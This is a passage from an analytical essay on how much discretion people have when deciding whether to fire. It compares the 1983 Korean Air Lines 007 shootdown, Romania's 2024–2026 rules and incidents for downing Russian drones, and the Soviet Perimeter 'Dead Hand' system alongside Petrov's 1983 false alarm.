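The airliner then began a routine climb that Tokyo had just cleared. It slowed, and Osipovich overshot it. The command centers took the climb for what ICAO calls "an evasive action". At 6:22 the order to destroy the target came again. Kornukov complained that it was already "getting out into neutral waters". Osipovich fired two missiles, and the first exploded at 6:26. ICAO could not establish whether the airliner was still inside Soviet airspace. It concluded that time had become the paramount concern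 in the command centers, which had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the plane even though some doubt apparently remained.

It is less clear who made the final decision. Kornukov gives the order in the transcripts, but Sayle notes that the recordings and the newspaper *Izvestiya* also point to General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the Far East military district. So Kornukov may have been passing on an order from above.

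Osipovich had the best view of the target, but his accounts conflict. In 1991 he said he had no idea it was a passenger aircraft, and ICAO reports that he explained this by saying Soviet pilots did not study foreign airliners. Five years later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, he said he had seen two rows of windows and known it was a Boeing. Even in his earlier account, he could see that it was unlike any military aircraft he knew. Sayle found that he did not volunteer this to his controller.

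### What Soviet law required

The order of 5:53 set a border crossing as its threshold, regardless of the aircraft's identity. Sayle traces this to two recent Soviet laws. Article 36 of the border law of November 1982 told air defense forces to use weapons when they could not stop a violation or detain the violator "by any other means". An article of the air code followed in May 1983. On Sayle's reading, the two together gave commanders no discretion and made no exception for lost airliners. The Soviet news agency TASS later called the attack "fully in keeping with the law", according to *Aerial Intrusions by Civil and Military Aircraft in Time of Peace*.

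The law may not have been quite so rigid. Sayle first came across the argument in a Soviet propaganda paperback that defended the attack, and the claim that the officers had no choice helped that defense. The officers also acted that night as if they had some choice. They withdrew one order to fire and tried to make the plane land, and someone had to judge whether "other means" had failed.

The passages Sayle quotes do not, however, provide for letting an intruder leave. Commanders could stop it, detain it or fire on it, but they had to act before it left, and a plane can cross southern Sakhalin in only about nine minutes. Kornukov treated the plane's imminent departure as a reason to hurry, though it could have been a reason to let the plane go, since leaving would end the violation.

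The United States had handled a similar case differently two years earlier. On November 8, 1981, Soviet Aeroflot flights to and from Washington strayed over an air base in New Hampshire and a nuclear submarine facility in Connecticut. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the United States responded by suspending two Aeroflot flights.

### Penalties for holding fire

Only thin evidence supports one explanation for the haste on Sakhalin, that Soviet officers had seen colleagues punished for letting earlier intruders escape. The obvious occasion for such punishment was April 4, 1983, when American carrier planes spent seven minutes over Zeleny, a small island in the disputed Kurils. Sayle describes a furious Soviet protest to the American embassy, but no disciplinary action against the air defense forces. Osipovich recalled 1983 as a difficult year with numerous American intrusions, which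 suggests pressure on pilots but not punishment.

The penalties Sayle does report all came later. Colonel General Semyon Romanov, chief of staff at air defense headquarters, lost his post immediately after the airliner's destruction and went to East Germany to inspect troops. *Izvestiya*'s reporters did not know whether he was removed for speaking out of turn at a press conference or because the plane had crossed Kamchatka unopposed. In 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defenses and landed in Red Square, and two radar officers reportedly received four and five years in a labor camp. Tretyak, by contrast, rose to command the Air Defense Forces after Rust's flight, and ACIG notes that Kornukov became head of the Russian air force in 1998. Osipovich never received the promotion and medals he had been told to expect.

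These careers suggest that an officer could be penalized more for letting an intruder through than for destroying an airliner, though they cannot prove that anyone on Sakhalin was thinking this way in 1983. To see how such thinking could affect the decision to fire, suppose an officer believes an intruder is civilian with probability *p*, and expects a penalty *S* for shooting down an airliner and *L* for letting a military aircraft escape. The expected penalty is then *pS* for firing and (1 − *p*)*L* for holding fire. An officer who cares only about penalties will fire whenever *p* is below *L*/(*L* + *S*). If the penalties are equal, the officer holds fire once the aircraft is more likely civilian than not. If *L* is nine times *S*, the officer fires unless at least 90 percent sure that the aircraft is civilian.

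Suppose superiors punish every escape, whatever the aircraft turns out to be. Holding fire then always incurs *L*. If *L* is larger than *S*, the officer will fire even when certain that the plane is full of passengers. A permission with such a penalty works like an automatic trigger. The rules still allow the officer to hold fire, but nothing the officer learns about the aircraft will change the outcome. A second look at the target is worth taking only if the pilot is free to act on it. Pilots chasing drones over Romania have more recently done so by declining to fire.

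### What else differed

Besides the consequences of refraining, Washington and Sakhalin differed in who could change the rule. Kennedy had both authorized the plan of October 23 and kept the decision to carry it out. When the plan no longer suited him, he replaced it, and nobody could accuse him of disobedience. Kornukov could not rewrite the border law, and Osipovich could refuse only by defying a general. Waiting did hurt Kennedy politically, and Dillon warned him of strong domestic pressure to act quickly, but no superior could dismiss him for waiting.

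Kennedy also had more time than the Soviet commanders did. A reprisal against the SAM site would do the same damage on Monday, two days late. The airliner was inside Soviet airspace over Sakhalin for only about ten minutes, and every attempt to identify it used some of that time.

Better information explains the outcomes less well. Kennedy held back although he had fairly strong evidence that a missile had hit the U-2. The plane lay on Cuban soil, its pilot was dead, and the Americans believed that the nearby site's radar had been operating as the plane passed. The officers on Sakhalin knew that a plane had crossed the border but were not sure what it was, and they fired anyway. The fighter pilot knew some of the facts that might have stopped them, such as the plane's lights and unfamiliar shape, but these reached the command posts late or not at all.

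Genuine error could explain much of this without any fear of punishment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* says American intercepts showed that the Soviets had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane. The expected consequences also differed. Kennedy thought a reprisal might lead to nuclear war, while the Soviet exchanges that Sayle quotes contain no discussion of how Washington might react. Rank, time, information, penalties and stakes all differed between the two cases, so comparing them cannot show which factor decided the outcome. The comparison does show that a rule's wording is a poor guide to how much freedom the person carrying it out has.

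### Whether waiting weakened American threats

A serious argument against Kennedy's restraint was that if a government prepares a reprisal and then does not carry it out, its opponent may stop believing its later threats. (North Korea has tried to avoid this problem by declaring its nuclear retaliation automatic.) McNamara warned on October 27 that the United States would look weak if it both stopped its surveillance flights and let a Soviet tanker through the blockade. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, favored destroying one SAM site because he thought the Soviets were "beginning to give way".

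John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted to tell Khrushchev that one more shot would bring an attack on the sites. Such a message would have come close to publicly committing Kennedy to an attack he was still free to decide against. Similar draft letters circulated in the room, but Kennedy did not approve a message to Khrushchev about the U-2. That night he also agreed to let the tanker through if it reached the blockade line, though he authorized more reconnaissance flights for Sunday.

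Khrushchev settled within a day. If skipping the reprisal had badly damaged American credibility, he would have had good reason to hold out for more, so his quick settlement counts against the strongest version of the worry about credibility. But on Saturday night Kennedy had also called up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel and 300 troop carriers, for a possible invasion. Khrushchev could reasonably have concluded that a much larger attack was coming.

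Khrushchev also won concessions. Kennedy's letter offered a promise not to invade Cuba, and that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would probably remove its missiles from Turkey in due course. Khrushchev might have accepted those terms even if he no longer believed in American reprisals. It is also uncertain what he could have inferred from the absence of a strike. The plan to hit a single site was secret, although Washington had announced that day that it would respond to interference with its surveillance flights. The Americans, for their part, did not know whether Khrushchev had ordered the shot. Vice President Lyndon Johnson had imagined "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger, while another official thought that a Soviet SAM crew could not have fired by accident.

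The Office of the Historian's *November 1962* lists a November 7 memorandum in which Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested how to respond if someone shot at or destroyed a surveillance plane. The administration evidently still thought it worth planning a reprisal for another incident, but this is little evidence of whether Moscow would have believed the threat.

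## Romania's rules for shooting down drones, 2024 to 2026

Romania shares a 650-kilometer border with Ukraine, and Russian drones attacking Ukrainian ports on the Danube sometimes stray across it. In September 2024, Romanian fighter pilots who caught up with one had no legal power to shoot it down. By October 2026, they were destroying drones within minutes of their entering Romanian airspace. Between those dates, parliament passed a law permitting pilots to shoot drones down, and a minister described the permission as an order. In at least three incidents during that period, crews with authority to fire held back, and in the third the drone hit an apartment building.

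### Rules written for aircraft with crews

The drone that most often enters Romanian airspace is the Geran-2, a Russian version of the Iranian-designed Shahed. It is about the size of a motorcycle, carries explosives and destroys itself on impact. One crossed the Danube delta shortly after 2 a.m. on a Sunday in September 2024. Two F-16 pilots tracked it by radar. It crashed in a field after more than half an hour in Romanian airspace and hurt nobody.

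According to Kyiv Post, which drew on the website Defense Romania, the pilots could easily have shot down the drone, but legislation from the early 2000s stopped them. They could attack an intruder only if they had positively identified it and it was committing a hostile or dangerous act, or was about to. They also had to fire warning shots and try to make contact first. A drone has nobody aboard to see a warning shot or answer a radio call, so these conditions made the permission a ban in practice. Euromaidan Press' *Romania allows military to intercept aerial threats after Russian drone incidents* describes a broader restriction, under which the military could not act against aerial threats unless there was an official state of emergency. Poland had similar legal problems, according to Defense Romania.

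The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, calls the Romanian government's early reluctance to fire on drones a calculated risk. Romania and other NATO countries did not want to give Moscow an excuse to call the alliance a co-belligerent in the war. Ukraine publicly urged Romania to destroy the drones rather than only intercept them.

### The law of 2025

On October 28, 2024, the Defense Ministry published a draft law on shooting down drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Romania's Defense Ministry proposes downing drones violating its airspace*. Parliament passed it in February 2025. The Constitutional Court upheld it in March, and the interim president, Ilie Bolojan, signed it on May 19, according to Romania Insider's *Romania enacts law allowing military to down unauthorized drones* (2025).

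Camera Deputaților's *Lege privind controlul utilizării spațiului aerian național* (2025), the text passed by the lower house of parliament, sets different rules for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Before destroying a crewed aircraft, the forces must normally identify it, give it instructions, intercept it and fire warning shots. They can skip these steps if a foreign military aircraft is attacking. If an aircraft has left its authorized route because its crew is lost, or because of bad weather or a technical fault, the forces may go no further than interception and must help it fly on or land safely. The Soviet laws behind the attack on Flight 007 apparently had no such exception.

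A drone that crosses the border illegally and flies without authorization "may be destroyed" (*poate fi distrusă*), disabled or taken over by remote control without warning. Whoever decides must consider the level of the threat, all the circumstances of the event and the priority of protecting human life, and may destroy the drone only as a last resort. Parliament could leave the two conditions so broad because it also required this judgment in each case.

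Designated commanders have the right "to order or to approve" the destruction of a drone and must report it to their superiors at once. The law therefore lets them either permit or order pilots to shoot a drone down. According to *DefMin Mosteanu* (Meilă, 2025), Defense Minister Ionuț Moșteanu signed an order on July 4, 2025, that left approval to the military commander of the operation. Pilots decide for themselves only in emergencies, such as when a foreign military aircraft attacks them.

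### Fifty minutes near the Danube

In the first well-documented use of the new authority, pilots did not fire. At 6:05 p.m. on September 13, 2025, a Geran drone entered Romanian airspace, where two F-16s were already on patrol. Romania's Ministry of National Defence's *Assessment of the incident produced by the penetration of a Russian drone* says the drone circled for about 50 minutes between the Romanian village of Chilia Veche and the Ukrainian port of Izmail, then left toward Ukraine. The pilots had only intermittent visual and radar contact with it. They received authorization to shoot it down, but when they had contact, "they assessed the collateral risks and decided not to open fire".

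After going through the mission report with the pilot who had led the formation, Moșteanu publicly called holding fire "a decision of professionalism and responsibility". Unlike the officers on Sakhalin, these pilots had a superior who praised restraint.

The ministry did not say what the collateral risks were or where the drone went after it left Romania. Any harm it did in Ukraine would also have been a consequence of holding fire, but one that fell outside Romania.

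On September 25 the Supreme Council of National Defense, which the president convenes, settled who decides on a shootdown. Marica reports in *Mission commander to decide on downing intruding military drones* that the mission commander decides whether to shoot down drones and military aircraft, while the defense minister decides for unidentified civilian aircraft or drones. However, the minister, quoted in Radio Romania International's *Procedures for airspace security* (2025), said the division concerns crewed aircraft and that the minister's authority over civilian ones remained "as before".

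The council's decision therefore changed less for drones than the headlines suggested, since the July order had already given commanders that power. There was a clearer gap in the rules for foreign missiles and crewed military aircraft. Romania had no legal procedure before the meeting establishing who could order them shot down, according to Ernst in *Romania's Defence Council summoned this week to address Russian drones threat*. The council also adopted a sequence for drones, which Ernst (2025) describes in *Romania sets rules for response to unauthorised aircraft, destruction a last resort* as identification, then jamming, then destruction if the first two fail. The technical details are classified.

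### Permission described as an order

By October the minister was using firmer language. Asked on October 22 whether the next Russian drone to enter would be shot down, Moșteanu said that it certainly would, and that the crew "will have orders to bring it down". But in the same answer he said that on the previous night Romanian and German crews "had authorisation to engage", as Năstase (2025) reports in *Any Russian drones entering Romanian territory to be shot down*. That day the Defense Ministry also referred to prior authorization.

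Both descriptions fit the law, because a commander can either order or approve a shot. Moșteanu could have been announcing that commanders would now order crews to fire, or just giving a blunt answer to a blunt question. The next incident suggests the second. On November 25, German Eurofighters and Romanian F-16s went up after a drone that entered Romania twice, the second time heading for Vrancea county, more than 100 kilometers inland. The crews came close to firing but refrained because of the risk to people on the ground, according to Fakti's *NATO refrains from shooting down Russian drone over Romania* (2025). If they had been ordered to shoot down any drone, they would have been disobeying that order, but Moșteanu publicly explained their restraint without criticizing it.

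The statement that morning from Romania's Ministry of National Defence, *Drone incursions into the national airspace detected by the Romanian Air Force*, quotes the same passage of the law as the ministry's September statement, including the words about destruction as a last resort. The published rule had not changed between the two statements, though a secret instruction could have. The drone turned out to carry no warhead, so holding fire did Romania little harm.

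### Four minutes over Galați

Holding fire had much more visible consequences on May 29, 2026, in Galați, a Danube city close to the border. Russia had launched 232 drones at Ukraine that night. Two F-16s and a helicopter took off at 1:19 a.m. with authorization to engage. According to Romania Insider's *Galați drone crash* (2026), radar operators detected a drone east of the Ukrainian town of Reni at 1:46, and it entered Romanian airspace at 1:52 and disappeared from radar four minutes later, after flying about 10 kilometers over Romania.

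The drone hit the top of a ten-story apartment building and exploded. It carried about 30 kilograms of TNT, according to European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026). A 53-year-old woman suffered first-degree burns, a 14-year-old boy had a panic attack, and 70 residents had to leave. *Romanian president calls meeting of top defense officials after Russian drone strike* (2026) counts the strike as the 28th violation of Romanian airspace since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the first in which anyone was hurt.

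President Nicușor Dan said the forces had standing orders to shoot the drone down as soon as they could do so without risking civilian casualties or damage on the ground. An order with that condition creates no duty to fire over a city, but somebody still has to judge when firing is safe. If the crew makes that judgment, the order leaves them about as much freedom as a permission with instructions to be careful. The acting defense minister, Radu Miruță, spoke of a permission when describing the same night. *Romania didn’t shoot down Russian drone to avoid causing greater damage* (2026) reports that the F-16 pilots had permission to fire but did not, because any shot in those four minutes would have caused greater damage in Galați.

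It is not certain, however, that the crews ever had a good shot to decline. Brigadier General Gheorghe Maxim, a deputy commander of the joint forces, gave several other reasons in European Pravda's *Romania explains why it did not shoot down Russian drone* (2026):

- Romanian forces may not open fire in a way that affects a neighboring country's airspace, which ruled out most shots during the six minutes when radar could see the drone over Ukraine.
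- Four minutes was an extremely short time in which to detect, identify and engage a target.
- The army needed the consent of property owners to deploy its Gepard anti-aircraft guns in peacetime, and had not obtained it everywhere.

DroneXL (2026) adds that the drone flew low enough to complicate radar tracking and was over a populated area the whole time radar could follow it. If Maxim's reasons are the main ones, legal limits and lack of time prevented a shot at Galați more than a pilot's choice did. Officials gave both kinds of explanation on the same day, and the two are compatible, but only Miruță's includes a decision by the crews.

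The light injuries do not show whether holding fire was right. Maxim said that destroying the drone over a populated area could have been as dangerous as its impact, or more so. A hit would have dropped wreckage, and possibly a live warhead, on another part of the city. But an explosion of that size in an occupied apartment could have killed a family. The crews had to weigh these risks without knowing which building, if any, the drone would hit.

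The crews also faced unequal blame. They and the government would have been responsible for anyone killed by a Romanian missile, while the foreign minister could call the strike on Galați "the full responsibility of the Russian Federation". This gives crews a reason to hold fire even when firing would be somewhat safer for the people below, the opposite of the bias on Sakhalin. There is no evidence that this bias influenced anyone that night, but a government that relies on its pilots' discretion should expect it.

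Romania responded by closing the Russian consulate in Constanța and asking its allies for anti-drone weapons. NATO did not open formal consultations. In *Romania dispatch*, legal correspondent Coca-Constantinescu (2026) calls that restraint deliberate and arguably prudent, but asks for clearer published conditions for shooting drones down. The same account describes an accident a week later, when a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the port of Constanța. Ukraine said Russian jamming had knocked it off course. Romania's own procedure puts jamming before destruction because jamming seems milder, but it can also send a drone into an unintended target.

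### The first shootdowns

By then, Romanian pilots had probably already shot down a drone over Estonia. *Romania scrambles F-16 jets to shoot down a suspected Russian ‘Shahed type’* (McNeil and Ghirda, 2026) reports that Romanian jets based in Lithuania destroyed one there in May 2026. The first shootdown over Romania came on July 24. Radar picked up a drone east of the port of Sulina at 9:39 a.m., according to *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace*, from Romania's Ministry of National Defence. The drone flew inland past Brăila and Fetești toward Buzău, and an F-16 shot it down near the village of Padina at 11:02.

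The crews delayed firing because they had to identify the drone by eye and then wait until it was over an area where a shot would not endanger civilians, according to *F-16 downs drone in Romania's airspace for first time* (Marica, 2026). President Dan said that the area was uninhabited, "so the pilot was able to fire without any risk" (quoted in Rennolds, 2026, *Romania says F-16 shot down drone over the country's airspace*). He slightly overstated the safety of the operation, because an Italian Eurofighter had fired first and missed, so search teams had to look for the remains of two missiles as well as the drone.

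By July 26 Romania had shot down three drones in three days, the last over the Black Sea. In August an F-18 on NATO duty destroyed another, according to Al Bawaba's *Drone illegally breaches Romania, F-18 fighter jet shoots it down* (2026). On October 17 Romanian F-16s shot down two more over the sea. These were probably jet-powered Geran-4s and were flying at about 450 kilometers per hour. The first spent about two minutes in Romanian airspace and the second about five, according to Greet's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace* (2026). Not every drone that entered Romanian airspace was shot down. EconoTimes' *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Two Drones Over Black Sea Waters* (2026) reports four other brief incursions during the preceding week.

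The two-minute interception suggests that having little time does not by itself rule out a shot. The crews over Galați had twice as long and a slower target, but the drone was flying low over a city in the middle of the night. The later shootdowns also support officials' explanation for the earlier restraint. If fear of Russia's reaction had been the real reason for holding fire in 2025, being over an empty field or open water should have made little difference. But the political mood may also have changed, since a Russian drone had by then injured two people in their home.

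Officials explaining the July shootdowns cited no new rule. Crews apparently went from holding fire to firing under the same law, which is possible because the law permits them to fire but does not require it. The drawback of this flexibility is that neither the Russian operators nor the Romanians living under the flight paths could have told from the law that practice was about to change.

### Whether "not over housing" would have been enough

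The crews knew things that the drone law's two conditions left out, above all what was on the ground. An obvious fix is to add a condition that nobody may fire at a drone over housing. A computer with a map could apply it, and in some of these cases the result would have matched the crews' decisions: no shot over Galați, a shot near Padina, and shots over the Black Sea. To that extent the crews' knowledge was not especially local, since anyone with a map and a radar track could have had it.

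The "not over housing" condition is harder to write than it looks, though, because debris can land some distance from the point below the drone. The Galați drone covered about 10 kilometers in four minutes, or about 42 meters per second. If a missile had hit it at 300 meters (a height chosen only for illustration), the wreckage would have fallen for about eight seconds and could have traveled about 330 meters forward, ignoring air resistance. A missile that misses can come down much farther away. A good rule would therefore have to cover an area that changes with the drone's height and speed and the direction of the shot. Software can calculate this area, but applying the rule would then mean estimating how much harm a shot would probably do, instead of just checking whether the drone is over housing.

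Even a perfect estimate of that harm is not enough to decide whether to fire. A crew that wants to protect people on the ground should fire when the expected harm from firing now (*F*) is smaller than the expected harm from waiting (*W*). *W* depends on where the drone is going, whether it is armed and whether a safer shot will come later. On July 24 *W* was fairly low because open country lay ahead, but over Galați there was no open country to wait for. A ban on firing over housing is based only on *F*, so it would forbid a shot over a few scattered houses at a drone diving toward a full hospital.

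September 13 is the case in which a rule based on the map might have led to a different outcome from the pilots' judgment. The Danube delta is thinly populated, and in 50 minutes the drone probably passed over places with no housing. A trigger with the added condition would probably have led to a shot, but the pilots, who could see the drone only now and then and were close to Ukrainian airspace, did not fire. They may have noticed a danger that no map showed, or they may have been more cautious than the rule would have required. Unless we know which risks they saw, we cannot tell whether their discretion protected anyone.

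The condition would do less damage in a permission than in a trigger, because crews with a permission could still decline a bad shot over an empty field. With a trigger, the weapon would fire even if a car on a country road or a fishing boat were under the drone, unless the map or sensors showed it.

New weapons may help more than rewording the rules. Romania has acquired the MEROPS system, which, according to McNeil and Ghirda, destroys incoming drones with relatively cheap interceptor drones about three feet long. If a smaller interceptor makes a miss less dangerous, crews will be able to fire in places where an F-16's missile would be too great a risk. The wreckage and the attacking drone's own warhead would still fall somewhere.

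## The Soviet Perimeter system and the officers in its bunker

The Romanian crews could study a map and talk to their controllers before deciding whether to fire. In the 1980s the Soviet Union prepared for a situation in which officers would have much less information. If a nuclear attack killed or cut off the country's leaders, a few officers deep underground would have to decide whether to launch the remaining missiles. The system built for this situation was called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. The better evidence suggests that it would have checked whether certain conditions held and then passed the authority to launch to the officers, although popular accounts often describe it as a machine that would have retaliated by itself.

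An enemy might prevent Soviet retaliation by destroying the capital, the same problem that had worried Eisenhower. Soviet communications made the problem worse. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officials, including A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had compared Soviet and American command systems for the General Staff. Kalashnikov calculated that only 2 percent of the missile silos that survived an all-out attack would be able to launch. Two Soviet research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 percent.

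### From the first alarm to the launch order

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains how leaders could change that in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). After a warning of attack, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could agree to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond, for example if a single missile had apparently been fired by accident.

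The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch if the leaders could no longer do so. Pieced together from several accounts, the sequence was as follows:

1. The leaders send the preliminary command during a crisis.
2. Sensors watch for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. If they detect explosions, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If the links work, it does nothing more.
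4. If the General Staff is silent, authority passes to the duty officers in the bunker.
5. If the officers decide to launch, command missiles take off and broadcast launch orders by radio directly to the surviving silos.

The evidence for the command missiles is the strongest. Several former officials described them to Hines, and the Soviet Union tested one in view of Western satellites. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from Kapustin Yar on November 13, 1984, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. The test showed that a command missile could launch another missile, but not who or what would have launched the command missile in a war. The evidence for the sensors is also fairly good. Four of Hines's interviewees mentioned them, but gave different lists of what the sensors measured.

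The evidence about the officers in the bunker is much narrower, and most of it comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the Soviet missile forces. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, published an obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today. In 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a flooded tunnel in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out of a mountain that was to house a command post. The next year his job was to fix Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985. He had visited its buried concrete spheres, where, in Hoffman's words, "a handful of duty officers" might have to decide whether to launch.

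Yarynich also gave details to Bruce Blair, the American researcher who revealed the system in *The New York Times*, and Podvig cites Yarynich's 2003 book for the conditions at the reserve post. Several accounts that look independent therefore depend largely on Yarynich, though he was exceptionally well placed. Later writers add details that are harder to trace. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts three duty officers in the bunker, while Imbrie and Buchanan's *Hitting the Books* leaves the decision to a single low-ranking officer.

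Perimeter's conditions were stricter than those in the American instructions of 1959, which let the Atlantic commander assume an attack on the United States if communications were impossible. Perimeter also required evidence of nuclear explosions. But one nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could have met both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting off contact with the General Staff. The system may have prevented this by requiring signs of many explosions, since one of Hines's witnesses spoke of seismic signs of a "massive hit". Otherwise the main protection was the first step, the preliminary command, without which the reserve post had no authority.

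### The automatic version

Soviet designers also considered leaving out the officers. In this version, sensors would have launched the command missiles directly once the leaders had switched the system on. Yarynich and Hoffman both relate that the Soviet side rejected this design, but Hines's witnesses contradict one another:

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic version |
|---|---|---|
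| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | In place in 1992; nobody needed to push a button; off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Former official in the Communist Party's Central Committee | Operational by the early 1980s, once a leader had released it |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer | Designed it and won approval from two senior officials, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
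| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff strategist | Considered, then rejected because it could start a war by accident |

Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so he was speaking as an insider. But Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice. If so, Korobushin helped stop the system and later told an American that it existed. He may have wanted Americans to believe in it, since he used it in the same interview to argue that American plans to strike the Soviet leadership would have been "futile". Alternatively, he may have meant a later system or described Perimeter carelessly.

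A 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, supports Surikov and Danilevich. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Belyakov's complaint that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would switch on in a crisis. He would hardly have written this if the system had been running for several years, as Kataev claimed. Kataev had also worked on defense industry for the Central Committee, apparently in Belyakov's department.

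Belyakov's complaint does not rule out that the automatic version was built after 1985. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea never had enough support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. Danilevich objected to the idea by saying that "automation is automation". Rejecting it would also fit the caution of earlier Soviet designers, who wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

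### Waiting out a doubtful warning

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely by calming Soviet leaders. A leader who expects to be dead in fifteen minutes, with nobody left to retaliate, has a strong reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If retaliation is assured, the leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Imbrie and Buchanan quote a former colonel, apparently Yarynich, who praised Perimeter for removing "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

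A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a leader believes that a warning is genuine with probability *p*, and that the reserve system would retaliate with probability *r* if the leader waited and died. Suppose also, for illustration, that the leader considers an unanswered attack exactly as bad as a nuclear war started by mistake. Waiting is then better as long as the chance that it leads to an unanswered attack, *p*(1 − *r*), is less than the chance that launching starts a war by mistake, 1 − *p*. With no reserve system, the leader should launch once the warning is more likely genuine than not. If *r* is 90 percent, the leader should wait unless at least 91 percent sure that the warning is genuine.

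The argument depends only on Soviet leaders trusting the system, so it holds even if the enemy has never heard of it. Deterrence, however, requires the enemy to know about the system, which is why Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity". Belyakov's proposal had included notifying the adversary, much as North Korea later announced automatic retaliation in a law.

It is hard to tell whether Perimeter calmed anyone. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had already chosen in the late 1960s to ride out an attack before retaliating, so Perimeter supported an existing policy. It could also have added to the danger once leaders had switched it on. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett describes a false indication from the Dead Hand as one way an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia could start.

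Assured retaliation also helps little if too few missiles survive to carry it out. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, as saying that Perimeter still worked and had been improved, but that "we will have little left" by the time it was used. A leader who agreed with Yesin would have less reason to wait for an attack to land before launching. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons on reliable data of a missile launch, before anything explodes, though Podvig doubts that the basic procedure has changed.

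### Petrov's report

On September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after the destruction of Flight 007, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

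In popular accounts, Petrov saved the world by staying silent. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors for an immediate counterstrike, and that he decided not to. Imbrie and Buchanan likewise write that reporting an attack would have meant the start of nuclear war.

Podvig corrects both parts of this story. Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, because the computer automatically sent it to the command center of the early-warning army, and it apparently went on to the General Staff. Petrov controlled the human assessment that followed, and he told the army command center that the alarm was false. If he had called it genuine, officers at three higher levels could still have rejected it. Podvig argues that the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would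 not have come.

Korobushin gave Hines a more alarming account of Soviet plans, in which leaders could launch before the first American warhead landed. But even in his account, they did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Radar would have found nothing on the night of Petrov's false alarm. In either account, Petrov's report alone could not have led to a launch.

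Other false alarms support the same conclusion. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data through the combat computer to impress a visiting party official. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The army command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land, and nobody had begun the procedure for retaliation by then.

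Podvig's reassurance has limits. He notes that the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents is virtually nonexistent, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the 1983 alarm seriously does little to show that it did not. A preliminary command would also have been dangerous, because it would have made the missiles able to launch. After Perimeter went on duty in 1985, the same command would have given the bunker officers their conditional authority too.

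Petrov's judgment was good, and he had several reasons for it. His crew checked the equipment and looked at the satellite's visual picture, which showed no launch. He doubted that the United States would launch a surprise attack with so few missiles. He also knew the computer's weaknesses because he helped maintain its software. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Even so, according to Imbrie and Buchanan, Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50 percent when he made his decision.

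American officers had a similar advantage during a series of false alarms in June 1980. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how they could see data directly from the sensors as well as the computer's assessment. In both countries, people caught the error partly because they could compare the machine's conclusion with other information.

### What the bunker officers could decide

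It is uncertain whether the officers in Perimeter's bunker had permission to launch or an order to do so. Podvig writes that the preliminary command would "authorize" the reserve post, and Hoffman describes a decision about whether to launch. Both descriptions sound like permission. But the missile forces could also have given the officers a standing order to use the leaders' authorization, as can happen with rules of engagement. Podvig calls the officers' degree of autonomy "unknown".

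It is equally uncertain whether the officers would have launched. The closest evidence comes from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one center obeyed. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it, so Soviet missile officers did not always follow instructions mechanically. But raising an alert is a much smaller step than launching missiles, and the incident happened in peacetime, when the officers had working telephones and no signs of war around them.

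The bunker officers would have had almost none of this. By the time authority reached them, the sensors would have reported nuclear explosions and the General Staff would have stopped answering. The officers might not have known who had attacked, how many weapons had exploded or whether anyone was trying to arrange a ceasefire. If the sensors and the links had both failed, the bunker could have received the same signals as in a real attack. The officers would have been free to doubt the machine but would have had little reason to.

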